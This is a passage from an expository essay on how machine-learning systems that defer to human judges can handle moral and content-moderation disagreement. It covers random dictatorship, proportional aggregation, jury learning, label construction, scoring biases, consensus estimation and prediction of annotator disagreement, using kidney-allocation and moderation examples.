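Handing each case to a random member of the population is a version of what economists call random dictatorship. According to Feffer and colleagues, its advantages are that each group wins disputes in proportion to its size and that nobody gains by lying, because any person's answer might be the one that counts. Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue that when a language model answers a controversial question, any one answer will leave out relevant considerations, so fairness may count against always giving the same one.

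People sometimes accept random decisions. In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, participants chose to flip a coin between patients they could not or would not choose between themselves. But a patient might accept a coin toss between equal claims and still object to choosing at random which doctor's values decide her case.

Feffer and colleagues also report economists' objections that a random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person selected. Richard Zeckhauser thought it might be inappropriate for "momentous social decisions". In a plain-language summary of the work (2023), Feffer adds that people may not feel comfortable being at the mercy of someone they don't know, even if the method is mathematically fair.

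Choosing judges by lot also means that a platform will remove one user's post and keep another's identical post. Neither user can learn the rules from the decision, and the only honest explanation for the difference is that they drew different judges. People can also exploit the random choice by uploading the same post several times. If each copy goes to a new random judge who removes it with probability 0.48, someone who uploads three copies has an 89% chance that at least one stays up.

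A maximal lottery is designed to respect majorities. It chooses among the options with fixed probabilities, set so that no other option or lottery would beat it in a majority vote on average. In the example with 23 voters, it would choose A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Halpern and colleagues present it as a way to avoid breaking a circle of preferences arbitrarily. But if one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses that option. With only two patients, it always gives the kidney to patient A, so the minority gains nothing from the lottery.

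A system can also divide decisions among groups without choosing at random. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Chandak, Goel and Peters start from the problem that a group of 51% that agrees on everything wins every majority vote. Their goal is that any group whose members always agree should win at least as large a share of the decisions as its share of the voters.

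One of the methods, Sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of one unit, which the supporters of the winning option split between them. It picks the option that keeps the largest total load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. After the seven have won twice, each carries a load of 2/7. A third win would raise that to 3/7, while a first win for the three would give each of them a load of only 1/3, so the three win. Over ten decisions, the seven win seven times and the three win three times.

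Chandak and colleagues tested this approach on the Moral Machine data, partly in reply to Feffer and colleagues. They trained a separate model on each country's answers and used the models' preferences as votes on new dilemmas. Where these preferences differed, the proportional methods spread satisfaction more evenly across countries than a single model trained on everyone's answers. Chandak and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

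Taking turns is more predictable than a lottery, but it still treats identical cases differently. A patient could be denied a kidney because the people who favour her claim had got their way too recently in other cases. That would be hard to defend to her, even if the decisions as a whole were fair to the voters. The method seems better suited to decisions that affect the voters themselves, such as which topics a shared forum allows, than to decisions about a third person.

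### Who belongs in the population

All of these targets depend on whom the designer counts. In the post example, the majority keeps the post because the insulted group makes up 30% of users, but would remove it if the group made up more than a third. The decision could therefore change if the platform counted only the people who saw the post, or only those who live where it circulated.

The split on the kidney pair comes from online participants, not from doctors or people waiting for a transplant. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who had completed enough questions. For similar participants, the split has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, after accounting for each person's repeated answers. That is precise enough to be fairly confident that patient A leads among such people, but it is weak evidence of what the patients and families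 affected by the decision would prefer.

Conitzer and colleagues propose starting from everyone the system will affect. They suggest choosing a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, letting people elect representatives, or letting them pass their vote to somebody they trust. Other people would have to speak for those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children. This still leaves difficult choices. A kidney decision affects the two patients most, but each has an obvious interest in the result. It also affects donors, relatives and everybody who may one day need a transplant.

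Gordon and colleagues built a system in which a moderator explicitly chooses whose judgments count. The system first learns to predict how each person who labelled a dataset would rate a new comment. The moderator then sets the make-up of a twelve-person jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The program draws matching people from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median of the averages.

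Eighteen moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, designed juries for a fictional social network, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of the juries. In the original dataset, 74% of the people rating comments were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many seats for non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many for non-binary jurors. On average, their decisions differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. These comments were more contested than the rest, with two people labelling the same comment disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

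This is good evidence that the choice of judges can change the outcome, though the 13.6% probably overstates the effect because the jury system also uses a different model from the standard classifier, which alone could change some decisions. The jury system predicted what the selected jurors would say more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05.

Gordon and colleagues warn that a moderator who selects racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, will get a racist model. They also warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it, much as lawyers in the United States can challenge the removal of jurors.

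In the post example, a jury with half its seats for each group would remove the post, since on average 60% of its members would favour removal. Supporters of this jury can argue that the people a post insults understand its harm better than others, and several moderators gave similar reasons. Critics can reply that the moderator has chosen the outcome by choosing the jury. Who is right depends on why the smaller group deserves extra seats, and one cannot determine that by measuring the split.

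### A fair procedure

People often accept a decision because of how it was reached. A losing candidate can think the voters made a mistake and still accept that she lost. On this view, the right answer to the kidney case is whatever a properly formed committee decides, so there is no separate answer to score the committee against. If everyone has agreed to choose a judge by lot, that judge's answer is right for the same reason.

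The standard deferral rule doesn't fit this target, because predicting the outcome of a procedure is different from carrying it out. If a machine could predict a committee's decisions perfectly, the committee would be unnecessary under any target that scores answers. But a patient entitled to have people consider her case would lose something, even if they would have decided the same way. Under this target, the machine should keep only the cases that people have agreed to let it decide.

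Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice. They claim that the process is correct but do not guarantee that the outcome is fair. However, the jurors in their system never see the comment being judged, and they cannot talk to each other or change their minds. A fair procedure includes both choosing whose views count and letting those people consider the case. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules alone cannot reconcile conflicting values, and that these systems may also need channels for debate.

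The evidence on what debate achieves is mixed. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran two large experiments in which people gave their opinions on moral questions individually, then met in groups of three to try to agree on a rating of how acceptable an act was. Groups that reached agreement often had members with extreme opinions and low confidence, and one member who was confident in a moderate opinion. These "confident grays" had the most influence on the group's answer, which suggests they acted as mediators.

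The groups in these experiments could compromise by choosing a number in the middle of the scale, but a committee allocating a kidney has to choose one patient. The results therefore may not mean that every hospital panel needs a confident moderate, though one might still help members agree on how much weight to give waiting time.

Face-to-face conversation may also produce agreement more often than people expect. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) had pairs of people briefly discuss how right or wrong something was and try to reach consensus. Other participants, who only imagined the conversations, predicted that pairs would agree less often than they did. A designer who leaves out discussion because it seems hopeless may therefore be too pessimistic, although the instruction to seek consensus may have made agreement more likely.

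Longer discussion does not always lead people to agree. In *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, 15 New Zealanders spent four days hearing experts from both sides and deliberating about whether to change the law. Their opinions became firmer and more polarized. Some who had been uncertain or supportive became strongly opposed, while others moved towards strong support. In *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, stakeholders discussed who should have access to costly new medicines in a public health system, and the organizers struggled to help them find common ground.

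These results don't necessarily count against discussion. A juror who arrives uncertain and leaves opposed may have learned what she thinks, and a fair discussion can end in clear disagreement. *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*, a plan for discussions among South Africans, does not treat changed opinions as a sign of success. It warns that more advantaged participants may dominate and that groups may move toward more extreme views.

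Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion can make people's answers to questions of fact more accurate. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* is both the title and a finding of a 2017 study of group debates. Researchers have no known answers to check against in a moral debate, so agreement alone doesn't show that a group's answers have improved.

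Fifteen people deliberating for four days is 60 days of work, which is far too much for deciding about a single post or kidney. A team could instead ask such a group to write a rule for a class of cases, for example one that states how many extra years of life should outweigh two years of waiting, and let the machine or individual judges apply it. The group may never agree, so its members should decide beforehand what to do in that case, such as accept a majority vote or leave those cases to the doctors.

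## Training the system when the labels come from the judges

After choosing a target, a team still has to express it in the training data. The surrogate loss requires a correct label, y, for every past case, but a hospital allocating kidneys has no such labels. It has only people's answers about earlier pairs of patients, often from the same doctors who will later receive the difficult cases, so it must build a substitute for y from those answers.

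### Substitutes for the correct label

The simplest substitute is one person's answer. The system then learns to predict the judge's answers if she provides the labels, or the answer of a randomly chosen person if each label comes from somebody drawn at random from the population.

Using one recorded answer as both the label, y, and the judge's answer, m, makes the judge look perfectly accurate. Suppose a moderator gives her usual vote on a certain kind of post 90% of the time. With one recorded vote per post, the system would learn to hand her all such posts unless training penalized deferral. If the team asked her about each post twice and used one vote as y and the other as m, the two would match only 82% of the time. A machine that always predicted her usual vote would match y 90% of the time, so the system would learn not to hand her those posts. The team therefore needs the second vote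 unless the target is whatever she says when she is handed the post.

A majority label only roughly captures the majority's verdict when few people label each case. With three people per case, about three in ten pairs like the kidney pair that splits 63.2 to 36.8 would be labeled with the less popular answer. A classifier that sees many similar pairs will still learn that patient A is the more popular choice, but its confidence will settle near 69.3%, the share of three-person panels that would favor A, rather than the 63.2% of people who do.

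A soft label keeps the shares. If pᵢ is the share of other people who gave answer i, the loss on one case becomes

−Σ pᵢ · log s(i) − p(m) · log s(defer),

where s(i) is the model's share on answer i and p(m) is the share of other people who gave the judge's answer. This serves the next person's verdict. It leads to the same deferral rule as training on one random person's label, but it uses all the answers and so has less noise. Shares from a few people are still crude. Three people will agree unanimously about the kidney pair 30% of the time, and the soft label will then look like that of an easy case.

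The team can also keep each judge's labels separate and train the machine to predict each judge individually. This suits a system like the one Gordon and colleagues built, in which a moderator chooses whose answers count. But it needs many answers from each judge, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects that workplaces rarely have them. If n fraud analysts all reviewed every case instead of dividing the cases among themselves, they could handle only 1/n as many.

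*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses a program to fill in the labels that a judge has not given. The program learns from a few pictures she has labelled, as few as 20 in one test, and predicts whether she would label each of the others correctly. Where it predicts a mistake, it picks a wrong label at random. The researchers tested this on ten simulated judges, each always right about most kinds of picture and always wrong about the rest. A deferral system trained on the generated labels performed nearly as well as one trained on the simulated judges' actual labels. However, the program describes a judge only by how she departs from the correct labels, so it needs those labels to begin with. If majority labels were used instead, the program would treat a moderator's considered minority view as a predictable error.

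### Scoring a judge against her own vote

Judges look more accurate than they are if they are scored against a majority label that includes their own votes. Suppose three people label each case and y is the majority label. On a case that splits the population evenly, a judge disagrees with y only if both of the others vote against her, which has a probability of 1/4, so she appears to be 75% accurate. Against the majority of three other people, she would be right only 50% of the time.

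If a share p of the population gives the leading answer, the judge's apparent accuracy is 1 − p(1 − p). For the kidney pair, p is 0.632:

| Substitute for y | Match rate of a machine that always chooses patient A | Match rate of one random judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answer | 63.2% | 100% |
| Another person's answer | 63.2% | 53.5% |
| Majority of three other people | 69.3% | 55.1% |
| Majority of three, including the judge | 69.3% | 76.7% |

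The machine does better than the judge when the majority vote comes from other people, so the system keeps the case. But if the judge's own vote counts toward the majority, she seems to do better than the machine, and the system hands the case to her.

The same reversal happens whenever p is below √½, or about 0.71, because the judge's inflated score is then higher than the machine's probability of matching a majority of three, which is 3p² − 2p³. If deferring carries no penalty, the system will hand over every case with a split closer than about 71 to 29, even when the judge has no information that the machine lacks. A team could easily miss this error, because it might expect a good system to hand over contested cases anyway.

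More labels per case reduce the problem. On an evenly split case, the judge's apparent accuracy falls to 69% with five labels, 64% with nine and 56% with 51.

The remedy is to score each judge against a version of y built only from other people's labels. With three labels per case, this leaves two, which may conflict. Discarding the conflicts would remove many of the contested cases and make the judges look more accurate than they are. Counting each conflict as half a match avoids this. On the kidney pair, it gives a score of 53.5%, which is the rate at which the judge matches one other person. A team that wants to score judges against a majority of three therefore needs four labels per case. It should also score the machine against the same versions of y, on cases that were not in its training data.

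### A pipeline that supplies its own labels

Leaving out one judge's vote does not help if the other judges share her mistakes. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies this problem in a closed pipeline, where the people who receive the deferred cases also supply the training labels. The paper's example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable records for training a classifier. It asks a few employees to judge the first applicants and gradually lets the classifier take over.

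The deferral rule in this system gives each judge a weight for each kind of case, and the classifier counts as one more judge. The weights add up to 1. When a correct label is available, each case changes the weights as follows:

- if judge i's answer matches y, her weight rises by a reward;
- if it does not match y, her weight falls by a penalty.

The same three researchers had used correct labels in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), where they proved that their training method moves weight towards the judges who are right. In the closed pipeline, they replace the correct label, y, with the pooled answer, ŷ. This can be the answer with more than half of the total weight, or the majority answer of a few judges whom the system picks at random according to their weights. A judge then gains weight by agreeing with the pooled answer, whether or not it is right.

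Suppose posts come in two dialects, and 70% of the judges are biased against dialect A. They are always right about posts in dialect B, but they are right only half the time about posts in dialect A. The other 30% have the opposite bias. If the system starts by sending each post to one random judge, its accuracy is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% for dialect B, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% for dialect A.

Keswani and colleagues claim that training on the pooled answers does not reduce this gap of 20 percentage points. Their proof covers the average effect of one step, in which one judge decides a post and her answer becomes the label. Suppose there are ten judges with weights of 0.1, and the judge who receives the post gains 0.09 while the other nine lose 0.01 each. If a post in dialect A goes to one of the three judges who are reliable on that dialect, the system's accuracy on dialect A rises from 65%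 to 68.5%. If the post goes to one of the seven biased judges, accuracy falls to 63.5%. The rise is larger but less likely, and the two cancel out:

0.3 × 3.5 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.

The same holds for any number of such steps. Each step gives more weight to whichever judge received the post, whether or not she was right, so on average the training cannot shift weight towards the reliable judges. In a single run, however, a judge who happens to receive the first few posts gains weight and then receives more. The system may end up relying on her almost entirely, and there is a 70% chance that she is biased against dialect A.

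The claim doesn't automatically carry over to a pipeline in which all ten judges vote on every post. Whether it holds depends on whether the seven biased judges make the same mistakes. If they err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, and an unweighted majority of the ten (with ties broken by a coin toss) is right on about 86% of posts in dialect A. The reliable judges match the pooled answer 86% of the time and the biased ones 58% of the time, so training shifts weight toward the reliable judges, as it should. But if all seven misread the same slang, they outvote the other three whenever they are wrong. The biased judges then match the pooled answer every time, the reliable judges match it only half the time, and training makes the system worse. A real bias against a dialect is probably closer to this second case than to independent errors.

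### Starting with a guess about who is reliable

Keswani and colleagues address this problem by giving the system information about the judges before training begins. The designer scores each judge from 0 to 1 on how well they suit each category of case, and sets the starting weights in proportion to these scores. A moderator who writes in the dialect of a post might score 1, and one who doesn't might score 0. In the hiring example, the score could depend on whether an employee works in the field the applicant wants to join.

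In the example with two dialects, suppose that the judges who are reliable on a dialect score 1 for it and the biased ones score γ:

| γ | Accuracy on dialect A | Accuracy on dialect B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 65% | 85% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 73% | 91% | 18 points |
| 0.2 | 84% | 96% | 12 points |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |

These figures come from the exact formula in the paper's appendix. The paper also gives a simpler lower bound of γ/2 for the gap, but this cannot be right because it would make the gap at least 50 points when γ is 1. In the table, vague information about the judges improves accuracy on both dialects but does little to close the gap between them.

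The researchers tested two versions of the remedy. Strict-Matching uses the scores only to set the starting weights and then trains as usual. Smooth-Matching keeps mixing the scores into the weights, but relies on them less as cases accumulate.

The first experiment used artificial data, with orange and blue points on a plane. Position was enough to classify the orange points, but the blue points had random labels, so no classifier could exceed 75% accuracy overall. One simulated judge labelled all the orange points correctly and 20% of the blue ones, and the other did the reverse. With starting scores of 0.6 for the better judge and 0.4 for the worse one, Strict-Matching reached 92% accuracy in the run the paper describes in detail. With equal scores it reached about 60%, the accuracy expected from choosing between the judges at random. Smooth-Matching did no better than about 75%. In this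 case, fairly weak initial information about the judges was enough to guide the training.

The second experiment was closer to content moderation. It used about 25,000 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not, and 40 simulated judges. Thirty were better at judging standard English and ten were better at African-American English. Within each group, accuracy on the stronger dialect ranged from just over 60% to 100%, and accuracy on the other dialect was 30 points lower. A committee of five judges, chosen according to the trained weights, decided each test tweet. In the condition below, the starting scores identified only two suitable judges for each dialect:

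| System | All tweets | Better-served dialect | Worse-served dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges chosen at random | 79% | 87% | 66% |
| Strict-Matching | 82% | 88% | 72% |
| Smooth-Matching | 83% | 90% | 72% |

The paper reports that standard English was the worse-served dialect, which doesn't fit the design. Three quarters of the judges were better at standard English, so a random committee should label roughly 88% of those tweets correctly and 66% of the others. The two dialects are probably swapped somewhere in the paper.

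The remedy added little in this condition. Training reached about 70% on the worse-served dialect without any starting scores and 72% with them, and the 72% varied by about five points between runs. Training alone probably helped because the simulated judges made their mistakes independently. The gap between dialects narrowed when the starting scores identified more of the suitable judges, especially under Strict-Matching.

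The remedy assumes that the designer can tell who is reliable before there are any correct labels. Reliable judges must also hold more than half of the starting weight for the system to be guaranteed to discover those the designer overlooked. Even then, a perfect judge gains weight on average only if her own starting weight is high enough. With 40 judges, one classifier and a committee of five, the threshold is about 1.25%, or half of an equal share.

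Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that all their judges were simulated and that the system still needs testing with real people. In both experiments, "accuracy" means agreement with the dataset's own labels, which the system did not see in training.

For a moral question, the starting scores also determine whose values become the training labels. A moderator who writes in a post's dialect is more likely to understand it, which is a good reason to trust her about what it means but a weaker reason to let her decide how much offence the platform should tolerate. The researchers also suggest labelling a few posts by hand and scoring each judge against those labels, but then whoever labels the posts decides which answers are correct.

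### Estimating a hidden truth from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate judges' accuracy without knowing which labels are correct. They assumed that every case has an unrecorded true answer, that each judge has her own error rates, and that judges make mistakes independently of one another given the true answer. The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority labels, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

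A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, each true half the time, and judge i is right with probability aᵢ on both kinds of case. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ).

If uᵢ stands for 2aᵢ − 1, this becomes 2P(agree) − 1 = uᵢuⱼ. Now suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32 and u₂u₃ = 0.24, so

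u₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

This makes u₁ 0.8, so the first judge is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. But the agreement rates would be identical if every true answer were reversed and the judges were 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. The data cannot rule this out, so the method has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

The method also cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose 20 of 100 posts in a dialect are abusive, and another 30 are harmless but look abusive to moderators who don't speak it. Three such moderators separate these 50 posts from the other 50 with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy. Their answers agree exactly as often as in the example above, so the method again estimates their accuracy at 90%, 80% and 70%. But they are wrong about most of the 30 harmless posts, and their real accuracy at identifying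 abuse is 66%, 62% and 58%. If a fourth moderator spoke the dialect and judged every post correctly, her answers would match that split on only 70 of the 100 posts, and the method would rate her no higher than the worst of the other three. Adding more moderators with the same bias would only reduce the uncertainty around the estimates, without correcting them.

*When Annotators Disagree*, a paper with code from Amazon, also uses agreement between annotators to estimate how noisy their labels are, and trains a model with those estimates. Any such method needs outside evidence to tell whether annotators agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

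### Complementing and deferring to several people

Recent systems estimate a consensus label and train the deferral rule on it. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called LECODU. It can let the machine decide alone, let one or more judges decide, or combine the machine's prediction with the judges' answers, which is called learning to complement. LECODU chooses the option that best balances accuracy against the number of human answers used.

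LECODU gets its training labels from CROWDLAB, a method that trains a classifier on the majority labels and then takes a weighted vote between the classifier and the human labels, giving more weight to those that seem more trustworthy. On a set of everyday photographs with three labels each, the majority label was correct for 91% of the photographs and CROWDLAB's label for 98%. With simulated people who were wrong half the time, the majority label was correct for 69% and CROWDLAB's for 98%.

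A classifier can correct scattered labeling mistakes because it learns what most pictures with the same label have in common. On a moral question, it would learn the pattern in most judges' answers, including any bias they share, and could then side with the majority against a judge who has good reasons for an exception.

Tests of LECODU compared its answers with the labels in each dataset. On 10,000 photographs, with at most 2,000 human answers, it was right 98.8% of the time, compared with about 97% for the machine alone and 95% for one person. This is good evidence that the method handles random errors well when a picture has a definite subject. The system treats all judges as interchangeable, which the researchers call unrealistic.

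*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) removed that assumption. Its system, CL2DC, chooses a particular judge for each case and lets the designer set the minimum share of cases that the machine decides alone. But it scores each judge against a CROWDLAB label that her own answer helped to produce, which is a milder form of the self-inclusion error. A judge with more influence on the consensus will seem more accurate, so the system may send her too many cases.

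The error may also affect the recorded "truth" in one of the medical datasets, which contains images of colon tissue labelled by three pathologists. Zhang and colleagues give the pathologists' accuracies as 91%, 88% and 99%, which add up to about 22 errors per 100 images. The pathologists split two to one on about 21 images in every 100. These two figures would be close if the recorded truth were the majority's answer, because each split would then count as one error.

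*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) adapts the system to judges who were not in the training data. It groups past judges by the mistakes they tend to make and trains a separate model for each group. A new judge is assigned to a group based on her labels for a small set of cases, and that group's model then revises her answers. On pictures of clothing, average accuracy rose from 66% to 88%. The researchers say that training uses no correct labels, since it relies on a CROWDLAB consensus, but the small set for new judges and the final test both have correct labels.

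Pitawela and colleagues count a change to a judge's answer as positive if it replaces a wrong label with the correct one. On the clothing pictures, the system made this change for 76% of the judges' wrong answers. If the "correct" label on a moral question were the consensus, the system would score higher on this measure by replacing a dissenting moderator's opinion with the majority's.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns as cases arrive, rather than from a fixed set of training labels. The available judges and their performance can change over time. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was correct. This requires less information than a full set of labels, but on a moral question somebody would still have to say whether the decision was right.

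### Whether there is a truth to estimate

A moral realist believes some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, agreement can be evidence about who should get the kidney, but only if people judge better than chance and err independently, the conditions Condorcet set. Both conditions are open to doubt. Whole societies once accepted slavery, and a method based on agreement would have given their view as the true answer.

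If anti-realists are right that moral claims are not true independently of people's attitudes, the method still produces a label for each case and an accuracy for each judge, but these only describe who tends to agree with whom. But some anti-realists hold that the right answer for a person is the one she would reach after reflection. Each person or group could then have a hidden answer, but there would be a single answer for everyone only if reflection would bring them to the same view.

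Assuming a single hidden truth can also make a contested case look settled. Suppose ten judges split six to four over which of two patients should get a kidney, and the method has estimated from other cases that each judge is 80% accurate. Each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The majority is two votes ahead, so the odds in its favour are 4², or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. A soft label would record the 60% vote share instead.

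A team can test whether one hidden answer per case fits its judges without first deciding whether each case has one right answer. It can fit one model with a single hidden answer for each case and another with a separate hidden answer for each group of judges on each case, then compare how well the two predict held-out labels. If the second model predicts better, a single label per case would count one group's consistent opinions as mistakes. If the first model predicts better, the judges probably share a standard, though that standard could still be wrong.

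## Deciding which cases to hand over, and to whom

For each new case, a trained system must decide whether to answer it and, if not, which judge to ask. Under the standard rule, the system hands over a case when the judge is more likely than the system to be right. On value questions, the system's predictions are often uncertain because people disagree, and then one judge's answer is weak evidence of what anyone else would answer.

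On the kidney pair, a machine that knew which answer led matched the next person more often than a random judge did. More generally, if a share p of the population gives the more popular of two answers, handing the case to a judge lowers the match rate from p to p² + (1 − p)², a drop of

p − p² − (1 − p)² = (2p − 1)(1 − p).

The loss is 4.5 percentage points when 95% of people agree, 12.5 points when 75% do, and zero when they split evenly. Handing over an evenly split case makes no difference by this measure, because the judge's answer predicts the next person's no better than a coin toss.

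A machine's prediction can also be uncertain when people agree. Suppose 95% of a platform's users would remove a post because of a new slang word, but the word was missing from the machine's training data, so it gives removal a 50% chance. On another post, users split 63.2 to 36.8, and the machine also gives removal a 50% chance because it can't predict which side is larger. Deferring to a random judge would raise the chance of matching the next person from 50% to 90.5% on the slang post, but only to 53.5% on the disputed one. The gain is more than ten times as large on the slang post, even though the machine's estimate is the same for both. A deferral system for value questions therefore needs to predict how much people disagree as well as what they will say.

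### Four situations

The right decision depends on whether the machine can predict the population split, whether people agree, and which target the team has chosen:

| Situation | Majority's verdict | Next person's verdict | Fair treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, people agree | Machine answers | Machine answers | Machine answers, unless the few dissenters belong mostly to one group |
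| Predictable, people disagree | Machine gives the leading answer | Machine gives the leading answer | Machine applies the agreed way of sharing decisions, such as taking turns |
| Unpredictable, people agree | One judge | One judge | One judge, unless the few dissenters belong mostly to one group |
| Unpredictable, people disagree | A panel | A panel, if the gain justifies its time | A panel with members from each group |

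Suppose the machine predicts that human judges would split 63 to 37 on a post. If the target is the majority's verdict or the next person's, the machine should give the leading answer itself, unless the judge who would receive the post knows something that isn't in the text. Without that knowledge, she only adds one more vote to the predicted split. Many designers would still want a human to decide, but a team that insists on this probably has another target, such as making a person answerable for every hard decision.

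Two targets don't fit in the table. If the decision belongs to one person, such as a patient choosing between treatments, that person should make it in all four situations. If the target is a fair procedure, the procedure determines who decides, and predicted disagreement matters only if people have agreed to take it into account.

If the machine can't tell whether people would agree on a post, the system can ask two judges separately. Suppose half of the posts the machine can't predict split judges 95 to 5 and the other half split them 63.2 to 36.8. Two judges would agree on 90.5% of the near-unanimous posts and 53.5% of the disputed ones. If they disagree, the chance that the post is near-unanimous falls from 50% to 17%, so the system should treat it as disputed. If they agree, the chance rises only to 63%, so more than a third of the posts they agree on would still be disputed ones.

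### Predicting disagreement before asking anyone

Simple features of a text are weak predictors of whether people will disagree about it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features, including hedging and conditional language, across many labelling tasks. Only length had a clear association, with people disagreeing more about longer texts. A useful predictor probably has to learn from past cases that several people judged.

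In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues wanted to identify patients whose doctors would disagree. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. For more than 20% of the photographs, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

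Raghu and colleagues compared two methods of predicting how much doctors will disagree about a case. In the indirect method, a classifier predicts the share of doctors who will give each grade, and a formula turns those shares into a disagreement score. In the direct method, a model learns to predict the score itself. They proved that the indirect method tends to overestimate disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks.

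The earlier example of kidney patients with medical files shows why. Without access to the files, the machine correctly predicts that about 63% of judgments will favour patient A, and the indirect method therefore gives a 46% chance that two judges will disagree. But two judges who have read the same file disagree only 18% of the time, because 90% of judges who read it choose the same patient. A model trained on actual disagreements would learn the 18% rate. The indirect method would wrongly classify these cases as disputed, although one judge would be enough.

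The direct method did slightly better on the eye photographs. Given one photograph with high disagreement and one with low disagreement, it scored the disputed one higher 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best indirect version. Raghu and colleagues also tested both methods on photographs for which three specialists had agreed on a diagnosis after discussion. The task was to rank these photographs by how far individual doctors would depart from the agreed diagnosis. The direct models were about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the indirect models were about as accurate as one based on four.

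The direct method had a much larger advantage in a study of value judgments. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) examined arguments on controversial topics. Online workers had labelled each argument with the human values behind it, such as achievement or personal security. The study used eight values and the four workers who had labelled the most arguments in common. The indirect method predicted each worker's label and checked whether the predictions differed, while the direct method predicted disagreement itself. With Llama 3.1 as the language model for both methods, the direct method scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines missed disagreements and false alarms. The indirect method scored 0.30, and random guessing scored 0.51.

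The indirect method may have done worse than guessing because it predicts each person's likeliest answer. Suppose each of the four workers has a 30% chance of seeing achievement behind an argument. The system predicts "no" for all four, and so predicts agreement, but the chance that all four give the same answer is only 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25%. The comparison also favoured the direct method because the researchers could use paraphrased examples to balance its training data, but not the indirect method's.

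Many datasets have only one label per case, too few to train a predictor of disagreement. A team might instead ask a general-purpose language model to estimate how people's labels would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The models did better when asked what proportion of people would choose a label than when the researchers sampled ten answers and counted them. In 95% of comparisons, the direct estimates better tracked which cases people disagreed about.

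Ni and colleagues also compared conventional chatbots with reasoning models, which developers train on problems that have a single checkable answer. On a random sample of cases, where people mostly agreed, the reasoning models' estimates were slightly closer to the real splits. But on cases where at least a third of people took the minority view, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons. A model can therefore do well on a random sample and still fail on disputed cases, which a deferral system most needs to recognize. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a team should repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

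An estimate can also rank cases roughly correctly but get the size of the split wrong. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) had language models predict whether people in moral scenarios would decide to report someone. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.90 with human answers but were off by an average of 22.7 percentage points. An error of that size could make a 63 to 37 split look like 86 to 14, or put the wrong side ahead.

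### Comparing the machine with a crowd

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) used predicted disagreement to decide when a machine should abstain (give no answer). They first trained a model on soft labels, hoping it would be less confident about disputed texts. With only a few labels per text, it often remained confident, so they kept an ordinary classifier and separately estimated what a crowd would say.

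The system has three parts. The base model, a language model trained on majority labels, divides its confidence among the possible labels. The crowd estimator predicts the share of people who would choose each label. The calibration step measures the distance between the two distributions, and the system abstains if that distance is above a threshold.

The researchers built the crowd estimator differently for each task. No hate speech dataset had more than five labels per text, so they looked for annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts. They trained a small network to imitate each annotator and combined the networks' answers. The other task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For this task they had sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, so they could train a network to predict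 directly what share of the crowd would choose each label.

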